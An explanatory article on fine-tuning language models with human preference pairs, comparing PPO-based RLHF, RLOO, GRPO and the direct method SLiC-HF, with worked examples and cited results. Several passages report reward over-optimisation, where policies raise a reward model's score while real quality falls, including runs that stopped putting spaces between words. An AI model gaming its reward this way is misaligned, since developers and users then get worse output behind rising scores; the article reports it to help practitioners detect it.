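# Fine-tuning language models on human preference pairs, with and without reinforcement learning

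## Preference pairs and the objective both approaches share

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, after which it is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Preference fine-tuning is one of the steps that turn the model into an assistant. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers then adjust the model to write more like the chosen responses.

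Developers can fine-tune a language model on human preference pairs in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns from people's choices to assign a score to any response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct methods, such as *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) and *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), use no reinforcement learning. They train the language model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

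Developers now rarely use preference training alone. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented model, was trained on about a million example responses, then on about a million preference pairs, and then briefly with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts.

### Imitation and its ceiling

Developers first train the network on prompts paired with good example responses, raising the probability it gives to each token of the response. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same loss as the original training and changes only the data. Preference training starts from the resulting network, called the SFT model.

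Much of SFT's weakness comes from treating the example as the right answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also raises the probability of every example in the training set, including careless ones. During training the model always continues human-written text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike any it was trained on.

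Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred a large supervised model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones only 43% of the time. The model had learned to imitate those human-written summaries. Zhao and colleagues make the more general point that writers of web summaries did not always write well, and that maximising the likelihood of their text cannot supply what they left out.

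A supervised model can outperform its references. Stiennon and colleagues found this on news articles when the model kept to its most probable tokens, plausibly because the most probable continuation leaves out many of the mistakes individual writers make. The references were also weak. The researchers read 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference, and in 13 of them the reference omitted a key point. The team did not have the budget to spend as many labelling hours on better SFT examples as on preference comparisons, so it is unknown how much good examples alone would have improved the model. Better references can raise the quality SFT reaches, but they don't provide information about which of two acceptable-looking responses is worse.

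### Why raters compare

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. Lambert's main explanation for why such data work so well is that raters find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The preferred response doesn't have to be correct, only better than the other.

Raters could instead score each response alone, say from 1 to 7, but scores bunch up. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores and direct comparisons for the same responses, and about 80% of the responses scored above the midpoint. When they ranked the responses by score, the ranking disagreed with the direct comparisons in 58% of cases for human annotators and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of this disagreement arose because equal scores counted as disagreeing with a definite pick, and the disputed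 pairs tended to be close in quality. But annotators also applied different criteria, rewarding dense, detailed responses when they scored and accuracy when they compared.

Comparison has drawbacks too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, found that placing responses side by side magnifies small differences in tone and style, while scoring each one alone can miss subtle differences. A choice between two responses also doesn't show how much better the preferred one is. Comparison still became standard practice, and Zhao and colleagues call it more reliable than scoring.

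### Sequence likelihood

Both training routes need the probability of a whole response, its sequence likelihood. This is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt asks what to take to the beach and the response is "Bring a towel". The model gives "Bring" a probability of 0.5, then "a" 0.4, then "towel" 0.8. Leaving aside the marker that ends the response, the sequence likelihood is

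0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16

Products like this shrink quickly as responses get longer. A hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each give a number with thirty zeros after the decimal point, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here, the sum is −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.22 = −1.83, the natural logarithm of 0.16. Each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a probability of at most 1, so a longer response nearly always has a lower likelihood than its own opening, however good the added text is.

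### From picks to rewards

To learn from picks, RLHF and DPO both assume a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

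The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

Training a reward model means finding the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(dispreferred)). The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

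The formula describes raters reasonably well. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked how often people had chosen the response that their reward model scored higher, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With helpfulness data alone, the rate followed the logistic curve closely; with harmlessness data mixed in, the model was slightly underconfident. The formula also implies that careful raters can often disagree. Two people who each independently pick A with a probability of 73% will agree only about 61% of the time.

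The model cannot represent circular preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards for the three responses fits. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction to transitive preferences as one reason to replace the single reward with a game between responses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found such circles in pairwise judgements. SLiC-HF does not need the formula, because its loss depends only on which response won.

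### The objective

With a reward in hand, the obvious plan is to make it as large as possible. That fails, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. So the objective includes a charge for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. Writing π for the policy (the language model in training, seen as a distribution over responses) and π_ref for the reference model, the aim is to maximise

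E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the responses the policy generates. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely generates.

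The number β scales the penalty on the log ratio between the policy and the reference model. The policy gives "Bring a towel" a likelihood of 0.16. If the reference model gives it 0.08, the log ratio is log 2, or 0.69. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs, which makes the penalty only 0.035. With this β, the policy could make a response nearly 500 million times as likely as the reference model does, and the penalty would be only one point of reward.

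When β is very large, the penalty for moving away from the SFT model outweighs any gain in reward, so the policy remains the SFT model. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest, even if that score is a mistake. The policy's responses also lose variety, and Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the penalty is to prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers.

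Between the extremes, divergence rises steeply as β falls. Three of the 1.3-billion-parameter policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained shared a starting model and a reward model. Their divergence from the SFT model was 3.8 at β = 0.10, 9.4 at β = 0.07 and 19.0 at β = 0.05, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five. The team also had labellers judge policies optimised to many different strengths. As optimisation increased, summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted score kept rising, a failure called over-optimisation. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. No single value of β is safe in every setting, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling both β and the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

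PPO approaches the objective's maximum by sampling responses, scoring them and making limited updates to the policy. DPO starts from the same objective and uses an exact formula for the optimal policy to turn the objective into a loss on preference pairs. SLiC-HF has a broadly similar aim, but its loss contains neither a reward nor a KL term. The loss on a pair falls to zero once the preferred response's log-likelihood exceeds the other's by a margin δ. An added SFT term keeps the policy near its starting point, which Zhao and colleagues compare to the effect of the KL penalty.

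### The two datasets

Much of the early evidence on these methods comes from two collections of human judgements.

Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") consists of forum posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues filtered some 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and used about 117,000 of them for training. More than half of the posts come from a single forum on relationships. The team also collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. The summaries came from a mixture of human references, several generations of supervised models and early PPO policies, so anyone who reuses the data trains largely on other models' writing. Labellers received paid training and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, labellers agreed with the researchers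 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

To collect Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the better response and the conversation continued from it. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response, so the conversations become more harmful as they proceed and the labels must be reversed for training. Rafailov and colleagues report 170,000 dialogues in the dataset, while Bai and colleagues' batch counts add up to 162,000 comparisons, of which 44,000 concern harmlessness.

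The instructions mostly left workers to judge "helpful" and "harmful" by intuition, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time on average. They seldom checked facts and often preferred responses with broken web links. HH also lacks the example responses that SFT needs, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred responses, which means the starting model also depends on the preference data.

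### Win rates and length

Researchers mostly report results as win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. A win rate of 50% means parity, and the meaning of any other figure depends on which responses the system is compared with. For TL;DR, these are usually the human reference summaries. For HH, Rafailov and colleagues used the preferred responses from the test set. The judge may be a person, a trained ranking model or a general model such as GPT-4.

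Length is the best-known distortion. A longer summary covers more of the post, and judges reward coverage. Preference training also makes responses longer. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, responses averaged about 24 words from the SFT model and 37 to 41 from the tuned models, while the human references averaged 27. Some of the bias is in the reward models. When people improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time.

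Stiennon and colleagues corrected for summary length with a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the identity of the two systems and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal length. Their larger model's win rate against the reference summaries fell by about five points, to roughly 65%, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over supervised training. Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by length relative to the reference and compared quality within each group. Both corrections take credit away from summaries that are longer for good reason as well as from padded ones.

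The wording of the prompt also affects GPT-4's judgments. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so they added a question about conciseness. For one pair of systems, this raised the win rate from 47% to 54%, changing which system won. Human judges gave a win rate of 58%.

Judging responses by comparison also biases the result. Bansal and colleagues selected responses with two reward models, one trained on comparisons and the other on scores, and measured each selection's lead over the untuned model. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model's selections led by 11.2 points and the score-trained model's by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A win rate therefore favors any system that learned from pairs, whether through PPO or a direct method.

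### The stages side by side

| Stage | PPO | SLiC-HF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SFT on example responses | SFT on example responses | SFT on example responses, or on preferred responses if there are none |
| Human judgements | Collect preference pairs | Collect or reuse preference pairs | Collect or reuse preference pairs |
| Extra network | Train a reward model on the pairs | Train a ranking or reward model and use it to sort new SFT samples into pairs; the direct variant skips this | None |
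| Final training | Sample from the policy, score with the reward model, update with PPO under a KL penalty, repeat | Minimise a margin loss on the pairs plus an SFT term | Minimise a classification loss on the pairs, measured against the frozen reference model |

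## Running and tuning PPO with a reward model

Training with PPO needs an SFT model, a reward model and many settings. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the TL;DR experiments of Stiennon and colleagues from scratch, using open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They published their code and described more than 20 implementation details they considered important, some of which they had to infer from OpenAI's code.

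### Training the reward model

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number. The copy can already process posts and summaries, so it mainly has to learn which summaries people prefer. Training minimises the average Bradley-Terry loss over the pairs. Huang and colleagues made one pass through 92,858 pairs in batches of 64.

The new layer outputs a number at every token, but the loss uses only the number at the end-of-text marker. In one example from the 1-billion-parameter model, the output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end marker, and only the 0.65 is a valid score. A response without an end marker therefore has no valid score. Newer reward models also compute the score from the end marker, including the one described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which is built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

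After training the reward model, Huang and colleagues shifted its scores so that the human reference summaries averaged zero. The zero point is otherwise arbitrary, but PPO needs a meaningful one because it combines the scores with fixed penalties.

Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. The three model sizes reached 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are better than they sound because people often disagree about these summaries too, and because the test pairs were unusually varied, with 241 pairings of source models against 47 in the training data. Accuracy was almost the same on news articles, which the reward models had never seen.

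However, average accuracy can hide large differences between batches of labels. The smallest model was right 77.1% of the time on one batch and 50.8% on another. Huang and colleagues also compared the reward models' choices with those of GPT-3.5. The two larger models agreed with it on 73% and 77% of pairs, but the smallest agreed on only about 40%, which is worse than chance.

### Sampling and scoring responses

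PPO repeatedly samples responses, scores them and updates the policy. It usually needs four networks in memory: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model (also called a critic).

Huang and colleagues sampled 512 summaries of posts from the SFT dataset in each cycle, until they reached a million summaries, or between eight and nine passes through the posts. They sampled 53 tokens for every summary and discarded anything after the first end marker. A summary without an end marker received a fixed score of −1, which pushes the policy to end its summaries within 53 tokens.

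Next comes the KL charge. PPO applies it token by token, so the reward for token t is

r_t = −β · [log π(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)]

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The final token also receives the reward model's score. Added up over the response, the charges equal β times the log ratio of the two sequence likelihoods, as in the shared objective.

In the "Bring a towel" example, let β = 0.05 and let the policy and the reference model differ only on "a", which the policy gives a probability of 0.4 and the reference model 0.2. The KL penalty is then 0.05 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.035, all of it from that word. If the reward model scores the response at 2.0, the total reward is 1.965.

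### Estimating advantages

A reward model score of 2.0 doesn't show whether the response was better than usual for that prompt, or which words helped. PPO therefore estimates an advantage for each token, which is how much higher or lower the reward from that token on was than the value model had predicted.

The value model outputs V_t, its prediction of the total reward still to come just before token t. The prediction error for a single step is

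δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

and the advantage adds up the errors from that step onwards, with less weight on later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

This is called generalised advantage estimation. The full formula also has a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less, but developers usually set it to 1 for language models. The example works out as follows with some made-up predictions.

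| Token | Reward | V before | V after | δ | Advantage at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| a | −0.035 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.135 | 0.70 |
| towel | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| end marker | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The choice of λ can change the direction of the update. At λ = 0, the advantage of "a" is its own δ of −0.135, so the policy learns to write it less often. At λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction, 1.965 − 1.2 = 0.765, so the policy learns to write it more often. A low λ makes the estimates less noisy but more affected by the value model's mistakes.

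Most implementations then normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The value model trains at the same time by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

### The clipped update

For each token, PPO compares the current policy with the version that sampled the batch. Their probability ratio is

ρ_t = π(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

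and the quantity to maximise is

min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The usual ε is 0.2.

Suppose the probability of "a" has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.5, and its advantage is +1. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Raising the probability past 0.48, where the ratio reaches 1.2, doesn't increase the objective for this token.

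When the advantage is −1, the limit applies at the lower end instead, so pushing the ratio below 0.8 gains nothing. But if the ratio is 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped value, −1.5, so the update can still lower the ratio and undo a change that turned out badly.

The clip limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but many small moves can still take it far from the SFT model. The KL penalty, weighted by β, limits that drift over the whole run. Huang and colleagues made four updates on each batch, or roughly 7,800 updates over the million summaries.

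### Settings and training curves

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned PPO for HH dialogue and competitive programming. Several of their dialogue settings differ from the summarisation settings.

| Setting | Huang and colleagues, TL;DR | Xu and colleagues, HH | What a bad choice looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL strength β | 0.05 | 0.1 | Too low: divergence keeps climbing. Too high: divergence stays near zero and the score barely rises |
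| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.00001 for the policy, 0.000005 for the value model | Too high: sudden jumps in divergence and many clipped tokens |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 | Too few: a jagged score curve, and test results that can fall below the SFT model's |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 4 | Too many: the clipped share grows with each pass |
| λ | 0.95 | 1 | Too low: the score levels off early |
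| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | Too low: near-identical responses and little to learn from |
| Maximum length | 53 tokens | 256 tokens | Too short: many responses hit the limit without an end marker |

Over-optimisation makes the reward curve the least trustworthy of these signals. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds, and two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' policy had reached 19 with the same β. Both runs got higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time, and the policy had begun omitting spaces between words. Checking the divergence curve or reading a few samples would have revealed the problem.

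The pattern also occurs outside preference data. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on small reinforcement learning runs with automatically checked answers, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and accuracy diverge like this, Verma first looks at each component of the reward and audits what the model is doing. The evaluation also has to be large enough. In another of Verma's cases, a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500.

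The right β is hard to predict. On HH, Xu and colleagues' evaluation score was 0.705 with no KL penalty, 0.720 at β = 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. The team kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation data, and stopping early also limits drift, so the good result at zero does not show that the penalty is useless. On programming problems, a 13-billion-parameter model did best at 0.1 and almost as well at 0.2.

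### The details behind the TL;DR reproduction

Huang and colleagues singled out several details that are easy to miss because the code runs without them:

- Dropout must be off. This training technique randomly disables parts of a network, so the same token gets a different probability each time. The ratio ρ should be exactly 1 on the first pass through a batch, and with dropout it isn't. The KL charge becomes unreliable too.
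- The end marker and the padding token must be different. Padding fills short texts up to a common length, and the SFT loss ignores it. If the two share a symbol, the loss also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop.
- A summary without an end marker needs the fixed score of −1.
- The value model should start from the reward model. The team cites earlier work in which this improved the first updates and reduced drift.

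They gave reasons for these choices but didn't measure the effect of each one by retraining without it. The one detail they did test was an optional step that divided each batch's rewards by their standard deviation. This made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. Among summaries of similar length, the versions with and without this scaling did about equally well, so the lower win rate was mostly due to length.

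The full recipe worked with a single learning rate for SFT, reward modelling and PPO. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human references nearly 80% of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, but they also had a higher win rate at every length. The recipe is therefore fairly robust for larger models, but not at every size, given the failures at 1 billion parameters. The smallest reward model's poor agreement with GPT-3.5 may partly explain those failures, though the team did not test this.

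### How much tuning matters depends on the task

Xu and colleagues started with a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 and measured the effect of adding advantage normalisation, then a larger batch, then a reference model that slowly follows the policy. After each update, the reference model's weights move a small step towards the policy's. The KL penalty then measures distance from a recent average of the policy, which lets the policy move further from the SFT model.

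The HH column below shows the average score from a reward model that the team used only for evaluation. The APPS columns show the share of programming problems that a model solved within five attempts, at three levels of difficulty.

| Version | HH score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
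| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Testing only basic PPO would make PPO seem effective for dialogue but harmful to programming models. On HH, basic PPO achieved most of the gain, and the three techniques raised the score from 0.706 to 0.718, about 6% of the total improvement over the SFT model. On introductory programming problems, basic PPO cut the pass rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, but adding the techniques raised it to 44.4%.

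In Xu and colleagues' experiments, advantage normalisation added 20.1 points on introductory problems and the larger batch added 4.2, although they credit the larger batch with the greatest benefit. The order of the additions could account for some of the difference, since they didn't test a larger batch without normalisation.

The type of reward probably matters as much as the subject. In dialogue, a learned reward model gives every response a graded score. In programming, the reward was 10 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. When most attempts fail, a batch of 64 contains few successes, and each has a very large advantage unless the training code rescales it. The programming model was also bigger (34 billion parameters against 7 billion) and wrote responses up to four times as long. We can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed, but it shows that settings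 that suit one task can fail on another.

Dialogue still has settings that matter. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cost PPO 0.089 on HH, seven times what the three techniques added.

### Removing the value model

PPO's difficulties led many researchers to direct methods, but others kept reinforcement learning and simplified it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO protects against problems that rarely occur in fine-tuning. PPO was designed for policies that start from random behaviour, where a noisy estimate can cause a destructive update, but an SFT model is already competent. After the first token of a response, the paper's Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16.

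In experiments with PPO, the reward on HH fell steadily as λ decreased from 1 to 0, which suggests that the value model's errors hurt training more than its noise reduction helped. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and removing it did no harm and may have helped slightly.

They also questioned the division into tokens. The reward model scores only complete responses, so there is no real reward for a partial one. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, can treat the whole response as one action. It changes the policy in the direction of

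(R − b) · ∇log π(y|x)

where R is the score minus the KL charge for the whole response, ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, and b is a baseline, a standard for what counts as a good reward. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses a better baseline. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 3, 1, 2 and 2. The first has a baseline of (1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.67 and an advantage of +1.33. The second has an advantage of −1.33, and the other two have zero. RLOO therefore needs no value model, but it requires more sampling. Lambert explains that leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

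Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on preference data, using the same reward model across methods for each pairing of dataset and base model. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the reference summaries for TL;DR and the preferred responses for HH.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
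| RLOO, two samples per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO won every comparison, and even plain REINFORCE beat PPO. The size of the gap on HH is harder to trust, because PPO's responses from the Llama model averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, and a one-sentence answer is unlikely to win a comparison of helpfulness. Xu and colleagues, using the next generation of Llama at the same size, trained a PPO policy that beat the preferred responses on 57% of prompts and lost on only 22%, so PPO can clearly do much better on this dataset than 32%. On TL;DR, PPO was a respectable baseline, so RLOO's lead of 6.6 to 10.3 points is better evidence. A fully tuned PPO might close that gap, but RLOO reached its result with fewer parts to tune.

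### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also replaces the value model with a group of responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that response.

For rewards of 3, 1, 2 and 2, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO's advantages are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. Rewards of 2.1, 1.9, 2 and 2 give the same advantages, whereas RLOO's would shrink to a tenth of their size. GRPO therefore learns as much from a trivial difference between responses as from a large one, even though some trivial differences are just errors in the reward model.

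GRPO keeps PPO's clip but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. In the original experiments, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question and made only one update per batch. With a single update, the probability ratio between the new and old policies is always 1 and the clip does nothing, so the algorithm was closer to REINFORCE than its formula suggests.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, criticise dividing by each group's standard deviation because it biases the estimate and can make training unstable. Their alternative normalises advantages over the whole batch and needs only one response per prompt. They tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. On a set of difficult chat prompts, GRPO scored 46.8, REINFORCE++ 46.7, ReMax (which uses the policy's most probable response as the baseline)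 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. GRPO diverged from the reference model much faster than REINFORCE++ did, which could be harmful with a less reliable reward model.

That test didn't include PPO, but Hu and colleagues did compare it with the other algorithms on mathematics problems that a model solves by writing Python code. REINFORCE++ with a group baseline averaged 24.1% accuracy, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. These small differences on a task with checkable answers are weak evidence about training on human preferences.

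### What practitioners use now

Recent accounts of which algorithm is most used divide roughly by task. Hu and colleagues still called PPO the dominant algorithm for learning from human feedback in 2025. For reasoning models, which learn from problems with checkable answers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant choice. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with it. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) describes PPO as the most widely adopted algorithm overall and GRPO as becoming more common. These are brief remarks by people in the field rather than counts of use, and large developers seldom publish full training recipes.

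The shift to checkable answers has changed the training settings as well as the algorithm. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common and that many reasoning projects turn them off. *Reasoning Curriculum* removed the penalty to encourage exploration. Removing it is riskier with a learned reward model, because the policy can over-optimise that model.

Developers of agents that search for information still commonly use the older PPO and REINFORCE algorithms as well as GRPO, according to *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026). In the paper's experiments, GRPO runs often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE trained stably. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that needed one step of research but worse on those that needed several.

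## Sequence likelihood calibration on human feedback (SLiC-HF)

SLiC-HF does any sampling before training and then trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a training step takes about as long as an SFT step. PPO and simpler related methods generate new responses throughout training.

### From reference texts to human preferences

The method grew out of work on summarisation that used no human preferences. SFT doesn't teach a model which of two imperfect summaries is better. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had BART, a summarisation model, write several summaries of each news article. They picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. BART gave the best summary a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time.

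The team then trained the model on its own summaries, sorted by ROUGE. For each pair, the better summary's length-adjusted log-likelihood had to exceed the worse one's by a margin that was larger for summaries further apart in the ranking. After training, the model gave the better summary a higher probability 79.6% of the time. A model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, so the team kept the SFT loss as well.

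Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) called their version of this idea sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. Most of these Google researchers later worked on SLiC-HF. They ranked a model's samples by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the reference, and compared four losses. The simplest, which requires a fixed margin between the log-likelihoods of two samples, did best. It improved ROUGE scores by 4.27% over SFT, compared with 3.47% to 3.63% for losses that used the similarity scores themselves or a whole ranked list. They concluded that the order of the samples matters more than their exact similarity to the reference, which suits human preference pairs because these record only an order.

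Both methods still score a summary by its similarity to a reference, so they don't reward it for being better than the reference. SLiC-HF, introduced by Zhao and colleagues in May 2023, keeps the simplest loss but replaces similarity with human preference.

### The loss

For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻, the loss is

max(0, δ − log P(y⁺|x) + log P(y⁻|x)) − λ · log P(y_reg|x)

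where P is the probability under the model in training. The first term is the ranking loss. It is zero when the preferred response's log-likelihood is at least δ higher than the other's. Zhao and colleagues used δ = 1, which means that the preferred response must be at least 2.7 times as likely. Below that margin, the loss rises by 1 for every unit of shortfall.

The second term, the regulariser, is the ordinary SFT loss on a target text y_reg, multiplied by a weight λ. The target can be the human reference summary or the best of the model's own samples.

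Suppose δ = 1 and the model gives the preferred summary a log-likelihood of −42 and the dispreferred one −40. The ranking loss is 1 + 42 − 40 = 3. Training raises the preferred summary's log-likelihood and lowers the other's until they reach, say, −40.5 and −42. Now 1 + 40.5 − 42 is −0.5, so the ranking loss is 0 and only the regulariser contributes to the gradient.

The ranking loss depends only on the gap between the two summaries' log-probabilities. It would also be zero at −50 and −51.5, where both summaries have become far less likely than before. The regulariser counteracts this drift by keeping the target text likely.

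Unlike PPO and DPO, SLiC-HF needs no frozen reference model, because every probability in its loss comes from the policy. The regulariser limits drift from the SFT model indirectly, by continuing to train the policy on text from the SFT data or generated by that model.

Regularising without the frozen model seems to do little harm in summarisation. In their 2022 paper, Zhao and colleagues compared the SFT regulariser with a KL penalty that does use the frozen model. Training with the SFT regulariser improved on SFT by 4.06%, and training with the KL penalty by 4.09%. With no regulariser, the improvement was still 3.48%. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 500 on TL;DR, and the win rate, judged by a separate language model, stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. One plausible reason is that the ranking loss falls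 to zero once a pair reaches the margin, which limits how far the policy can drift.

### Two ways to get the pairs

The direct version trains the SFT model on existing human comparisons, with the reference summaries as targets for the regulariser. It needs no sampling and no ranking model, so it is almost as easy to run as SFT. Its weakness is that other models wrote most of the responses, and their summaries may differ considerably from those of the model being trained.

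The sample-and-rank version makes new pairs from the model's own responses:

1. Train a ranking model on the human comparisons. It reads a post and two summaries, labelled A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. Each human comparison appears in both orders during training.
2. Draw 8 summaries of each post in the SFT dataset from the SFT model. Zhao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens at each step.
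3. Run a knockout tournament among the 8 summaries, with the ranking model as judge. Four matches leave four summaries, two more leave two, and a final decides the winner.
4. Treat each of the seven matches as a preference pair and train on the pairs with the SLiC-HF loss.

For TL;DR's roughly 117,000 training posts, this yields about 820,000 pairs, more than twelve times the number of human comparisons. The tournament also gives good summaries more weight, because the overall winner appears in three pairs, always as the preferred response, while a first-round loser appears in only one.

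Sample-and-rank can work without reference summaries, because the best sample can serve as the regulariser's target. It requires a good ranking model. Zhao and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter model to rank the output of a 770-million-parameter one, and found that smaller ranking models did not train reliably.

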